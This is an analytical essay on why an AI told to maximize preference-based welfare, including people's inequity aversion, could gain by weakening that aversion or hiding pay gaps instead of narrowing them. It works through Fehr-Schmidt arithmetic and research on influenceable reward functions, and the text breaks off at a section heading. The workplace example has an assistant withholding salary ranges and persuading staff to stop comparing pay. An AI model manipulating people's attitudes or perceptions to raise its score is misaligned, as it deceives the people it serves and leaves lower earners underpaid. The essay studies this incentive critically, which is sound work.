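# Incentives for a welfare-maximizing AI to reduce people's inequity aversion instead of reducing inequity

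## How people's dislike of inequality enters a welfare score

Inequity aversion is a person's dislike of unequal or unfair outcomes, strong enough that they would give something up to avoid them. Economists have studied it for about three decades, mostly by watching how people divide small sums of money in laboratories. It matters for AI design when someone instructs a system to maximize people's welfare, as measured by their own preferences. If people prefer fair distributions, the system's target depends on both how fair outcomes are and how much people care about fairness, and the system may be able to alter how much they care.

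Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to answer staff questions and advise managers on salaries. Colleagues who do similar work earn different amounts, and those who earn less resent it. The company has told the assistant to make its staff as well off as possible by their own judgment. The assistant can advise managers to narrow the pay gaps. It can also answer questions about pay, month after month, in ways that make staff mind the gaps less. Either approach raises measured welfare, but only narrowing the gaps by raising pay adds to the company's wage bill.

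This possibility leads to harm only if people's dislike of inequality counts in the score, the score rises when that dislike weakens, the system finds a way to weaken it, and people are worse off or wronged as a result. No known study tests all four conditions in one system, so we have to consider the evidence for each separately. The first is the easiest to establish, because economists have argued for counting the dislike and computer scientists have written down objectives that count it.

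### Welfare by people's own preferences

Preference-based measures of welfare assess how well a person's life is going by how well it satisfies that person's own preferences, whatever those are. Welfarism is the view that one should judge outcomes only by the welfare of individuals. *Fairness Versus Welfare* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2003) describes a welfarist analyst as first working out how a policy affects each person's well-being, then using only that information to make an overall judgment, which may favour some distributions over others.

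The simplest welfare score adds up what everyone gets. This sum ignores who gets what, so salaries of 90 and 10 score the same as two salaries of 50. One way to account for inequality is to change how the amounts are added, for instance by giving extra weight to whoever has least. The designer then has to decide how much extra weight to give, which is a moral judgment that the people affected may not share. The other way is to keep the plain sum but add up how well off people are, including the effect of their dislike of inequality. If staff dislike the gap between 90 and 10, that dislike makes each of them less well off and so lowers the sum. The designer then seems to need only good measurements and no theory of justice.

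Kaplow and Shavell provide the clearest basis for the second repair, although they take no position on which distribution is best. They count anything a person values as part of well-being, including goods and services, aesthetic fulfilment, feelings for other people and "tastes for fairness". They write that a person might feel better knowing that vicious criminals get their just deserts, much as another person enjoys art or fine wine. How much such a taste counts is an empirical question that depends on how much weight people actually place on it.

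Kaplow and Shavell refuse to give fairness any further weight as a principle independent of well-being. Their main reason is that any such principle will sometimes recommend a policy that makes everyone worse off. They mostly target ideas such as corrective and retributive justice, and they exempt many purely distributive principles. Philosophers dispute whether a conviction about justice is a taste at all. But in a score built on this account of well-being, fairness can have less weight next year than it has today if people's taste for it weakens, and nothing else in the account makes up the difference. Kaplow and Shavell discuss changing preferences in a late chapter of their earlier book on the same thesis.

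### The Fehr-Schmidt utility function

To put a dislike of inequality into a score, a designer needs it as a number. The usual tool is a utility function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, call it the most cited and influential model of how people care about other people's outcomes. For two people, i and j, with outcomes xᵢ and xⱼ (their pay, say), the utility of person i is

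Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The first term is what person i gets. The second is how far i is behind j (zero if i is not behind), multiplied by alpha, the weight i puts on having less than others. The last is how far i is ahead of j, multiplied by beta, the weight i puts on having more. Economists often describe alpha as envy and beta as guilt.

Suppose two colleagues earn 60 and 100, and both have an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 0.25. The gap between them is 40, so the lower earner's utility is 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40, and the higher earner's is 100 − 0.25 × 40 = 90.

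With n people, each person compares themselves with everyone else in turn, and the function averages the gaps:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The sums run over all the other people j. Dividing by n − 1, the number of other people, keeps the loss from growing just because the group is larger. If a third colleague earns 80, that person is 20 behind one colleague and 20 ahead of the other. The average shortfall and the average lead are both 10, so utility is 80 − 5 − 2.5 = 72.5.

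Fehr and Schmidt assumed that alpha is at least as large as beta, so that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, and that beta lies between 0 and 1. Someone with a beta above 1 would be willing to throw away their own money just to shrink their lead.

Under this function, a person who is behind gains when the other person loses. If the company in the two-person example cuts the higher salary from 100 to 80 and gives the money to nobody, the lower earner's utility rises from 40 to 50. A welfare score built on this function therefore counts envy along with any sense of justice.

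The other is that fairness here means equality. In *Social Preferences*, a long review of the field, Fehr and the economist Gary Charness (2024) concede that equity and equality are not always the same thing, and that merit and luck affect what people find fair. Staff may think a colleague has earned a higher salary by working nights, but the function still subtracts for that gap unless the designer has measured alpha for exactly that kind of gap. There is also no single standard of fairness to measure against. *Experimental Evidence on Attitudes Toward Inequality and Fairness* (2025), another review, describes how views of what is fair differ within countries as well as between them.

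### How large the weights are

Nunnari and Pozzi gathered 289 estimates of the two weights from 40 articles published between 1999 and 2022. They put mean alpha at 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642, and mean beta at 0.331, with a corresponding range of 0.266 to 0.396. Their method gives more influence to more precise estimates and allows for several estimates coming from the same study. At the mean alpha, earning 40 less than a colleague lowers a person's utility by about 19, in units of their own pay, which is a large loss to include in a welfare score.

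Alpha is also much less settled than the narrow ranges suggest. Of its 145 estimates, 57 (about 40%) are zero or below, and 36 of those are negative and statistically significant. The unweighted median is only 0.12. Most of these estimates are averages over a group of subjects, so the count does not mean that 40% of people are indifferent to being behind. Estimates of beta are more consistent, with 21 of 144 at or below zero. The two weights are almost uncorrelated (0.04) across the 140 cases with both, and alpha exceeds beta in only 57 of those cases.

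Much of the spread in alpha comes from the kind of task. In some experiments the subjects play a game against each other, such as the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the proposal and leave both with nothing. In others a single person chooses between allocations. The raw average of alpha is 0.63 in the games and 0.12 in the individual choices. Nunnari and Pozzi attribute the difference to reciprocity, because rejecting a stingy offer in a game also punishes the person who made it, so alpha reflects more than the dislike of inequality. Staff who resent a pay gap may likewise be reacting partly to the gap and partly to the manager who set it, so it is not obvious which alpha the designer of the workplace score should use. If the score is meant to count only the dislike of the gap itself, the lower alpha from individual choices seems more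 suitable.

Some well-known results support the same conclusion. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment by Charness and Matthew Rabin in which 69% of students preferred an allocation of 400 for themselves and 750 for another person to one of 400 each, even though equality would have cost them nothing.

Students may be a poor guide, though. Fehr and Charness also collect studies that classify people by their choices between an equal split and various unequal ones. Between 7% and 12% of people count as inequality averse in the student samples, compared with 23% to 68% in broad samples of the population. Nunnari and Pozzi find no reliable difference between students and other subjects in the average size of either weight. Both findings can be right, since the share of people who dislike inequality can differ between groups even if the average strength of the dislike does not, and only about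 a quarter of the studies in the meta-analysis included anyone but students. It seems safe to expect that a designer who asks a real workforce will find many people with positive weights, but it is hard to say in advance how large the weights will be.

The figures also differ between versions of the paper. An earlier version, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, used 85 estimates from 26 articles and found a mean alpha of 0.426 and a mean beta of 0.290. Fehr and Charness attribute to the same project 297 estimates from 41 articles, with a mean alpha of 0.533 and a mean beta of 0.326 (they write alpha with the opposite sign). No journal version seems to exist yet. EconPapers' *Details about Salvatore Nunnari*, a publication list from early 2025, includes the study only as a working paper, and the EconPapers catalogue entry for the study, dated May 2026,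 links to no published article. Both means are positive in all these versions, and they remain positive after Nunnari and Pozzi correct for possible publication bias, which lowers alpha to 0.340 and raises beta to about 0.40.

### A designer who counts inequality aversion

*Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, ACM FAccT 2024) proposes a way to build such weights into an algorithm's objective. In the paper, a planner divides goods among people. In the standard approach, each person reports how much they value each good, and the planner picks the division with the highest total value. People have no say in whether that total is the right thing to maximize. In the participatory approach, they also report their alpha and beta, and the planner uses these to compute each person's Fehr-Schmidt utility and maximizes the sum of those utilities.

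With two people the effect is easy to follow. Under the standard approach each good goes to whoever values it more. Under the participatory one, the planner hands a good from the better-off person to the worse-off person whenever the worse-off person values it at more than a fraction r of what the better-off person does, so long as the better-off person stays ahead. The fraction is

r = (1 − β₁ − α₂) / (1 + β₁ + α₂)

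where β₁ is the better-off person's weight on being ahead and α₂ the worse-off person's weight on being behind. When both weights are zero, r is 1 and the planner is back at the standard approach. With the averages from the meta-analysis, r is about 0.11. The planner would then move a good to the worse-off person even if that person valued it at little more than a ninth of what the other did. How much redistribution takes place depends very heavily on these two reported numbers.

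Shirali and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in total value, as the standard approach measures it, grows at most in proportion to people's inequality aversion and does not grow with the number of people. This limit compares well with rules that impose fairness from above. For example, requiring that nobody envy anybody else's share can cause a loss that keeps increasing as the group grows.

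The gain, measured by the utilities that include inequality aversion, can be arbitrarily large relative to the loss. One of their examples has as many goods as people. One person values every good slightly more than anyone else does, and each of the others values one particular good almost as much. The standard planner gives everything to the first person. Spreading the goods out barely reduces total value and removes a large gap between people. But the burden falls on the first person, who goes from having every good to having one. In the worst case, a person's share can shrink by a factor close to the number of people, even when inequality aversion is low.

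These results are theorems about a model and were not tested on real participants. They support the narrow but useful point that a planner can precisely include people's own inequality aversion in a welfare objective, and that there are respectable reasons for doing so. Shirali and colleagues assume that the planner knows everyone's true preferences and that those preferences stay fixed while it works. The planner can choose only who gets which good, so the paper does not address what happens when a planner can influence the people it serves. It does consider manipulation by participants, who might misreport their values to get more, and it describes a payment rule under which large misreports would not benefit them.

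### Distribution, perception and attitude

An AI system that talks to people all day has several ways to reduce the loss from inequality. In the Fehr-Schmidt function, that loss is a weight multiplied by a gap, and the gap that bothers a person is the one they know about. The system could therefore reduce the gap itself, how much people mind it, or how large they believe it is.

The system could change the actual distribution. In the workplace, this means reducing the differences between salaries, which also reduces the gaps in the function.

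The assistant could change perceived inequality, meaning the gaps a person knows of or compares themselves with. It might stop volunteering salary ranges, or steer a junior employee towards comparisons with other juniors. Neither would change the payroll or the employee's attitude to unfair pay. Shirali and colleagues cannot represent this kind of change, because they calculate the gap terms from what everyone actually receives, even though they call them people's "perceptions" of inequality.

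Or it could reduce inequity aversion in the strict sense, by changing the fairness attitude, meaning how much a person minds a given inequality. For example, if the assistant gradually persuades an employee who knows exactly what everybody earns that comparing salaries is petty, the employee's alpha falls.

Researchers who study people's views of inequality already try to separate perceptions from attitudes. *Measuring distributional preferences* (Cowell, Schokkaert and Tarroux, 2025) introduces a journal issue of fourteen papers titled "Inequality perceptions and fairness judgments". The separation is hard to make in practice, partly because the most common evidence is support for redistribution, which is an opinion about policy and measures neither perceptions of inequality nor attitudes toward it. *What do people value in equality?* (Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues, 2025) points out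 that as inequality within countries has grown, demand for redistribution has stagnated, even among people at the bottom of the income distribution. People may withhold support because they underestimate the gaps, think the rich earned their money, distrust the government that would do the redistributing, or do not much mind the gaps.

The welfare score has the same ambiguity. An employee loses no utility from a gap if they have never heard of it, if it no longer bothers them, or if the company has closed it. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell which of the three is true.

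## Theory: why the score rises when people mind inequality less

Adding up the Fehr-Schmidt loss from inequality over a population gives a short formula for average welfare, which can be used to calculate how much an AI would gain by making people mind inequality less. Schmidt and Wichardt (2018) derived the formula in *Inequity Aversion, Welfare Measurement and the Gini Index* to find out whether individual preferences could justify the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all incomes are equal and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

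### From individual dislike to the Gini index

Schmidt and Wichardt consider n people who have different incomes but the same alpha and beta, and they define welfare, W, as the average of everyone's Fehr-Schmidt utility. Their justification comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who imagined people judging a society without knowing which position in it they would have. Every position is then equally likely, so each person's utility gets equal weight in the average. Harsanyi also held that people in that situation would come to share the same preferences.

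The derivation is easiest to follow by taking people in pairs. In each pair, the person who earns less loses alpha times the gap and the person who earns more loses beta times the same gap, so together they lose (α + β) times the gap. The Fehr-Schmidt function divides these losses by n − 1, and averaging over the population divides them again by n:

W = μ − (α + β) / (n(n − 1)) · S

Here μ is mean income and S is the sum of the gaps over all pairs. The Gini index, G, is the same sum divided by n²μ. Replacing S with n²μG gives

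W = μ · [1 − (α + β) · G · n/(n − 1)]

In a large population n/(n − 1) is almost exactly 1 (in a company of 200 people it is 1.005), so the formula becomes

W = μ · [1 − (α + β) · G]

The average can also be written as a weighted sum of incomes, in which the lowest income has a weight of (1 + α + β)/n, the median 1/n and the highest (1 − α − β)/n. If α and β add up to 0.8, an extra pound for the lowest earner raises the score nine times as much as an extra pound for the highest earner.

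W falls when inequality rises, which is the result Schmidt and Wichardt sought. It also falls when α + β rises. Because the formula multiplies inequality by α + β, cutting either by a given percentage raises W by the same amount. In a population with a Gini index of 0.4 and an α + β of 0.8, the formula deducts 32% from mean income. Reducing either inequality or people's aversion to it by a tenth lowers that deduction to 28.8%.

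Schmidt and Wichardt wrote about measuring welfare and treated α and β as given. They do not claim that an optimizer could raise the score by lowering α + β, which is an inference from their formula. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, do make the general point that systems optimized for people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Strictly, the formula's α and β are the weights people would have in Harsanyi's imagined situation, and nobody can measure those weights. A company would have to use the weights its staff have today, which a conversation might change.

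The incentive arises only if the welfare measure takes its weight on inequality from people's own attitudes. In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen proposed a measure with a fixed weight, mean income × (1 − G), where G is the Gini index. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes this as the average value of the lower of two incomes drawn at random. For two people who earn 30 and 70, the mean is 50 and Sen's measure is 40. According to Stark and Budzinski (2021), in *A Social-Psychological Reconstruction of Amartya Sen's Measures of Inequality and Social Welfare*, Sen never fully justified including the Gini index, although in 1973 he described it as a sum of the "depression" people feel on finding that others earn more.

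Schmidt and Wichardt point out in the journal version, *Inequity aversion, welfare measurement and the Gini index* (2019), that Sen's measure is the special case of the new formula in which alpha and beta add up to 1. But Sen fixed the weight on inequality himself rather than basing it on people's feelings about inequality, so an AI scored by his measure would gain nothing from changing those feelings.

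In *On a Transformation of the Gini Coefficient*, Stark (2025) proposes a welfare function in which the weight on inequality comes from a survey, so that a government can adjust its policies to its population's "shifting preferences". Respondents would say how much a lower income would have to rise to make up for a rise in a higher one. Stark has a good reason for this, since people who grew up under communism, for example, may mind large gaps more than others do. But a government agency with such a target would also score better if the population came to mind gaps less.

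Schmidt and Wichardt warn against relying on the exact form of their result. Fehr and Schmidt designed their function to explain how individuals behave, and Schmidt and Wichardt suspect that the sum α + β is a by-product of the function's simplicity. The basic incentive doesn't depend on that function, because if utility is income minus some weight times a loss from inequality, lowering the weight raises utility whatever shape the loss has. The more specific results below, such as the exact trade-off between redistribution and persuasion, do require the loss to be linear.

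### Redistribution and persuasion with two people

Suppose two colleagues earn 30 and 70, with an alpha of 0.47 and a beta of 0.33, close to the averages in the meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi. The gap is 40, so the poorer colleague's utility is 30 − 0.47 × 40 = 11.2 and the richer one's is 70 − 0.33 × 40 = 56.8, for a total score of 68. (The large-population formula leaves out the factor n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two people, so it would halve the loss and give 84.) The table compares several things an AI might do.

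| What the AI does | Incomes | α + β | Poorer person's score | Richer person's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 and 70 | 0.8 | 11.2 | 56.8 | 68 |
| Moves 10 from richer to poorer | 40 and 60 | 0.8 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 84 |
| Halves alpha and beta | 30 and 70 | 0.4 | 20.6 | 63.4 | 84 |
| Does both | 40 and 60 | 0.4 | 35.3 | 56.7 | 92 |
| Moves 10, of which 5 arrives | 35 and 60 | 0.8 | 23.25 | 51.75 | 75 |
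| Halves both weights, then moves 10, of which 5 arrives | 35 and 60 | 0.4 | 29.1 | 55.9 | 85 |

Moving 10 from the richer colleague to the poorer one halves the gap and adds 16 points to their total score. Persuading both of them to mind the gap half as much also adds 16. An AI that looks only at the total has no reason to prefer either option, but the poorer colleague has reason to prefer the transfer, which raises their score to 30.6 and their pay to 40. Persuasion raises their score only to 20.6 and leaves their pay at 30.

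Persuasion also looks better by one common test of fairness, because it raises both people's scores, whereas the transfer lowers the richer colleague's from 56.8 to 53.4. To protect people, a designer might add a rule that the AI must not lower anyone's score. In this example, the rule would block the transfer and allow the persuasion.

If both methods were free, the AI would use both and reach a score of 92. The AI has to choose between them only when redistribution is costly, limited or forbidden, as it usually is. In the workplace example, talking to staff about pay is much cheaper than raising it.

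If half of any transfer is lost, perhaps to taxes and administration, taking 10 from the richer colleague leaves incomes of 35 and 60 and a total score of 75, compared with 84 from persuasion. Persuasion also weakens the AI's incentive to redistribute afterwards. The same transfer would have added 7 points before the two colleagues changed their minds, but adds only 1 after.

After persuasion, the AI would turn down a transfer that loses slightly more along the way. If only 3 of the 10 arrives, the transfer raises the original score from 68 to 71.4 but lowers the score after persuasion from 84 to 82.2. In general, a small transfer raises the score only if the share that arrives is more than (1 − α − β)/(1 + α + β). Halving α and β raises this threshold from 0.11 to 0.43. The same fraction determines when the planner described by Shirali and colleagues gives a good to the worse-off person.

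### Full equality, overshoot and the best targets

If the two colleagues each earn 50, their total score is 100 whatever their alpha and beta, because there is no gap for these weights to multiply. The AI therefore gains nothing from persuasion. At 40 and 60, halving the weights adds 8 points, half of what it adds at 30 and 70. The incentive to change people's attitudes grows with inequality, so an AI that has already redistributed a lot has less reason to persuade anyone.

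The formula gives the AI no reason to stop once people are indifferent to inequality. If it pushes α + β down to −0.2, the score at 30 and 70 is 108, which is higher than under full equality. Two people with such weights, taken together, enjoy the gap. The poorer one may be pleased that a colleague does so well, or the richer one may like being ahead. The AI then gains by widening the gap, since the score rises to 112 at 20 and 80 and to 120 at 0 and 100. A wider gap also makes further persuasion more valuable, because lowering α + β by another 0.1 adds 4 points when the gap is 40 and 10 points when it is 100.

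Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, believe that people with a negative beta exist but leave them out because they have almost no effect on the outcomes of the experiments studied in the paper. These people would have a large effect on a welfare score. A designer could count every negative weight as zero, which would remove the reward for pushing weights below zero but not the reward for reducing them to zero. Whether any system could push people's average weights that low is an empirical question, though some alpha estimates in the meta-analysis are already negative.

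With more than two people, alpha multiplies a person's average shortfall and beta their average lead, so the weights most worth lowering are the poorest person's alpha and the richest person's beta. Suppose five colleagues earn 20, 30, 40, 60 and 150. The lowest earner trails the others by an average of 50, so lowering their alpha by 0.1 adds 5 points to the total. The highest earner leads by an average of 112.5, so lowering their beta by 0.1 adds 11.25.

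A single conversation would raise the score most if it were with the colleague on 150. Incomes are usually skewed like this, with the top much further above the average than the bottom is below it. Still, every gap has someone on each side, so lowering everybody's alpha by 0.1 adds exactly as much as lowering everybody's beta by 0.1. But the gain from beta comes mostly from one person, while the gain from alpha comes from the other four. An assistant that talks to each employee separately could try to reassure the highest earner that they deserve their salary and encourage the lowest earner not to compare. We can't tell from theory which of them would be easier to persuade.

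### Can the scores before and after be compared?

All of these gains come from comparing a person's utility before and after their preferences change. Many economists would reject this comparison, and Baqaee and Burstein (2021) explain why in *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks*. A utility function represents how a person ranks options, given their tastes. People do not choose their tastes, so their choices do not reveal whether they would rather have one set of tastes or another. Baqaee and Burstein conclude that comparing utility under old and new tastes is "not meaningful", because the answer depends on which of many equally good numerical scales one uses.

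The poorer colleague's utility is 30 − 40α, which rises as alpha falls. But we could just as well set the zero of the scale at the worst possible division, in which this person gets nothing and the other gets 100. That division has a utility of −100α on the old scale, so the poorer colleague's utility at 30 and 70 becomes 30 + 60α on the new one. When alpha halves, it now falls from 58.2 to 44.1. Moving the zero doesn't change how the person ranks the options, and the unit is still their own pay, but it reverses the incentive to lower alpha.

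Oddly, the score from Stark's function can also rise when w, the weight on inequality, falls in a population with no inequality. For two people, the score is (1 − w) times total income minus w times half the income gap. If both people earn 50 and w falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the score rises from 50 to 75. Stark designed the function to rank policies for a population with a given w. It can do that, but it wasn't designed to compare different values of w.

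So a rise in the score is poor evidence that persuasion has made anyone better off. But the AI still has an incentive to persuade people, because it maximizes its score on the scale its designer chose, and the Fehr-Schmidt function, with utility measured in units of a person's own pay, is an obvious choice. A designer who takes the objection seriously should treat it as a reason to change the score.

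Baqaee and Burstein's measure holds preferences fixed at those people have at the end. It is the change in initial income that would have made the old situation as good as the new one under those preferences. If the AI changes only how people feel and nothing they receive, this amount is zero, so persuasion alone does not raise the score. Persuasion can still matter when pay also changes, because the pay change is evaluated using the preferences people end up with. Redding and Weinstein, whom Baqaee and Burstein discuss, instead rely on a particular numerical scale to measure welfare when tastes shift.

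Another defence of the comparison is that the loss from inequality is a feeling as well as a ranking. Fehr and Schmidt cite a study of about 10,000 British people in which Clark and Oswald found that job satisfaction is lower when similar people earn more, other things being equal. If the company measured welfare by how satisfied its staff feel, it could compare before and after in the ordinary way. But it would then not be measuring how well people's preferences are satisfied.

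Another way to choose a scale is relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utility to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, and then adds up the results. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, defend this rule from a set of axioms. They accept that the choice of scale is a moral judgment and that the rule treats people as having the same capacity for well-being even if they do not. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that such a rule is the only way to compare people's preferences and that it is unfair, so well-being cannot be the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Hausman's arguments fail to show that it is the only way.

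Rescaling can remove the incentive. Suppose the only options are the present incomes of 30 and 70 and an equal split of 50 and 50. The poorer colleague prefers the equal split at any positive alpha, so after rescaling, their score is 0 for the present incomes and 1 for the equal split. Halving alpha changes neither score, so the AI gains nothing from it.

Unlike the poorer colleague's ranking, the richer colleague's can flip. With a beta of 0.6, the richer colleague prefers the equal split, which gives them a utility of 50, to the present incomes, which give them 46. The present incomes therefore score 0 for both people. Once beta drops below 0.5, the richer colleague prefers to keep the 70, and the total score at the present incomes rises from 0 to 1. An AI that cannot change anyone's pay can therefore still raise the total by persuading the richer colleague to feel less guilty. At a beta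 of exactly 0.5, the richer colleague is indifferent between the two options, and their rescaled score is undefined.

An AI that can change pay has a different incentive. With the richer colleague's beta at 0.6, an equal split scores 2, the highest possible total, and lowering beta would only make the colleagues disagree. If beta starts at 0.33, the colleagues already disagree and either option scores 1, so the AI would gain by making the richer one care more about equality and then equalizing pay. The rescaled score rewards getting people to agree on whatever the AI can deliver, which is an improvement mainly when it can deliver equality.

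The rescaled score also depends on which options are on the list. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) accept this in *Relative Utilitarianism*, where they argue that comparisons between people must draw on other alternatives. Adding an option that pays the colleagues 0 and 100 lifts the poorer colleague's score at the present incomes from 0 to 0.6, though nobody's pay has changed. Alpha can also affect the rescaled score again. If the list consists of the present incomes, the equal split and a plan that would pay the colleagues 40 and 90, halving alpha raises the poorer colleague's rescaled score for the new plan from 0.14 to 0.26. Rescaling weakens the incentive to reduce alpha in the simplest case but does not reliably remove it.

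### How people behave when they mind less

The calculations so far assume that pay stays the same while attitudes change. But people who dislike inequality also act on that dislike, and some of their actions limit inequality. Fehr and Schmidt show that in the ultimatum game, the responder, who can accept or reject the proposed split, will reject any share below α/(1 + 2α). With an alpha of 0.47, the lowest acceptable offer is about 24 out of 100. Halving alpha reduces it to about 16. A proposer with a beta below 0.5 who knows the responder's preferences offers exactly this minimum, so the responder receives about 8 less money when alpha is halved.

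None of this loss appears in the welfare score. At the lowest acceptable offer, the responder finds accepting no better than getting nothing, so their utility is 0 before and after persuasion. If the proposer's beta is 0.33, their utility rises from about 58.8 to 61.6, so the total rises by less than 3 points, all of it from the proposer. If the offer had stayed at 24, the responder's utility would have risen by about 12. The lower offer therefore makes persuasion less rewarding for an AI that foresees it, and more harmful to the responder.

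Sometimes the proposer's response removes the incentive altogether. A proposer with a beta above 0.5 offers an equal split, which gives a score of 100. If the AI lowers that beta to 0.33, the offer to a responder with an alpha of 0.47 drops to 24 and the score drops to about 59. A far-sighted AI would therefore leave this proposer's beta alone, but an AI that measured the effect of changing attitudes before people renegotiated might lower it.

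Dislike of inequality also supports cooperation. Fehr and Schmidt report that in experiments where people can contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone, 73% of subjects contribute nothing in the final round. When subjects can pay to punish each other, about 80% contribute everything. In the model, one person with a high alpha and a high beta can be enough to keep a group contributing, because the others believe this person will punish them if they don't.

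Suppose four colleagues each have 20 to contribute, and every unit in the pot pays 0.4 to each of them. If all contribute everything, each ends up with 32. Three of them care only about money, while the fourth has an alpha of 1.5 and a beta of 0.6. Taking 1 from someone who holds back costs 0.15, so the fourth colleague's threat to punish is credible. If their alpha falls to 0.75, the threat is no longer credible, and all four may end up keeping their 20, which would lower the score from 128 to 80. Everyone had the same income at the start, so an AI had no inequality to make this person mind less and no reason to target them. But a system that lowered alpha across a whole workforce could stop people contributing as a side effect.

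*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports a related pattern in software agents that learn by trial and error. When the agents' rewards include Fehr-Schmidt terms, aversion to being ahead makes them share work that benefits everyone, such as cleaning a common area. Because the agents are simulated, the result supports the logic of the argument more than any prediction about employees.

The effect of inequity aversion on prices and wages depends on whether people can do something about an unequal outcome. In markets where several sellers compete for one buyer, Fehr and Schmidt prove that people's alpha and beta do not affect the price, because no single seller can enforce a fairer result. They expect fairness to matter more in labour markets, because a worker who resents a low wage can work less hard, and an employer who knows this may pay more. If an assistant persuades staff to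 resent low pay less, the employer has less reason to pay more, and the pay gap could grow.

None of the experiments above tests whether people who mind inequality less also vote less for reducing it, and there is some reason to doubt it. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of 300 people in the UK to choose between different distributions of life satisfaction. Most showed a clear aversion to inequality, which was unrelated to their political alignment. Cooper and colleagues did not ask about income or about votes on redistribution, so a link to voting remains possible but speculative.

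## Theory: which of a person's changing preferences the AI is scored by

The calculations so far compare a score before persuasion with a score after it, as though attitudes changed at once. A real assistant would spend time persuading people before it gained anything. Its designer would also have to decide which attitudes count during that time: the ones staff had when the assistant arrived, the ones they hold at each moment, or the ones they end up with. Carroll et al. modeled this choice mathematically and compared eight ways of making it. For the two colleagues who earn 30 and 70, the choice determines whether the assistant gains from persuasion at all.

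### A model in which the AI can change what people want

Researchers usually use a Markov decision process to describe an AI that acts step by step. This model lists the situations that can arise, the actions open to the AI, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function, which scores each step and never changes. The AI looks for the policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) with the highest expected total reward.

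Carroll and colleagues replace this one function with several, one for each state of mind a person could be in, and let the AI's actions change the person's state of mind. Their model covers a single person, but they suggest that it extends to a group if we treat the group's combined preferences as one reward function. The welfare score already combines preferences by adding up utilities, so the state of mind that matters for the two colleagues in the example is the sum of alpha and beta.

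A state of mind in this model includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief alone should usually not count as a change in what someone wants, but they doubt that anyone can reliably separate the two when learning from people's feedback. The model therefore treats hiding the salary ranges, which changes perceived inequality, the same as persuading staff that comparing salaries is petty, which changes their attitude to fairness.

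To say that an AI influenced someone, we need to know how that person would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with doing nothing. A policy influences people if it changes the probabilities of the different ways their reward functions could develop, compared with inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it influences people.

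The word "every" makes this definition strict. In the one-period example, a transfer and persuasion each added 16 points, so an AI that could choose either but not both had no influence incentive in this sense. The definition is also broad, because any change in preferences counts, whatever the reason for it. If an assistant closed some pay gaps and people then happened to care less about the gaps that remained, that would count as influence.

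Inaction is also hard to define for an assistant that answers questions about pay. It could mean silence, a link to the pay policy, or whatever a human personnel officer would have said. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and advise more caution where inaction is hardest to define.

### When persuasion pays

Suppose the two incomes stay at 30 and 70 every month. With the original attitudes, the score is 68 a month. During the first month, the assistant can persuade both colleagues to mind the gap half as much. The new attitudes last, so the score rises to 84 a month from the second month on. The conversations take up working time, which lowers the score once by 20 points.

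The company could ask staff every month how they feel and score each month by the answers. It could instead ask them once, at the end, to judge the whole period. Or it could measure their attitudes before the assistant arrives and score every month by those. The table gives the total score for each method.

| Months | No persuasion | Persuasion, by each month's attitudes | Persuasion, by final attitudes | Persuasion, by initial attitudes |
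|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 48 | 64 | 48 |
| 2 | 136 | 132 | 148 | 116 |
| 3 | 204 | 216 | 232 | 184 |

If the AI is scored by each month's attitudes, persuasion lowers the first month's score to 48 but raises the total score when the horizon, the period over which the AI adds up its score, is at least three months. If it is scored by final attitudes, two months is enough, because the persuaded colleagues judge even the first month leniently. If it is scored by initial attitudes, persuasion never raises the total, because the gap counts as heavily as before and the 20 points are lost.

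Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the monthly result as their Theorem 1. It assumes that people can have only two sets of preferences, that the effects of actions are known with certainty, and that people never change back. Under these assumptions, changing people is optimal over a long enough horizon if the changed people, judged by their new preferences, yield a higher long-run average score than any policy that leaves them unchanged. In the example, the average is 84 with persuasion and 68 without it. Persuasion lowers the score only once, so its effect on the average shrinks as the number of months grows. Even if it lowered the score by 1,000 points, persuasion would give a higher total from the 64th month.

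The assumption that people never change back matters a great deal here. If the new attitudes wore off after a month and each renewal took 20 points off the score, persuasion would lose points at every horizon. It would gain points in the long run only if each renewal took off fewer than the 16 points a month it brings in. The theorem also compares persuasion with the best the AI can do without it, so an assistant that could equalize pay without losing points would gain nothing from persuasion.

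In this example, persuasion is worse than no persuasion by either set of attitudes. Judged by the original attitudes, it wastes 20 points. Judged by the new ones, every month would have scored 84 without persuasion, and the colleagues would have kept the 20 points. The AI persuades them only because its score compares numbers across the two sets of attitudes, so it scores higher by moving people to the set with higher numbers.

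Carroll and colleagues construct a case with the same structure. A person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but after being influenced rates them at 25 and 20. An AI scored by the person's current preferences influences them at every step but the last. Defending this score on the grounds that people are better off at 25 than at 5 requires comparing well-being across different sets of preferences, a comparison Baqaee and Burstein reject. Carroll and colleagues would respect the judgment that both sets of preferences share, which is that inaction is better than influence.

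### The eight objectives

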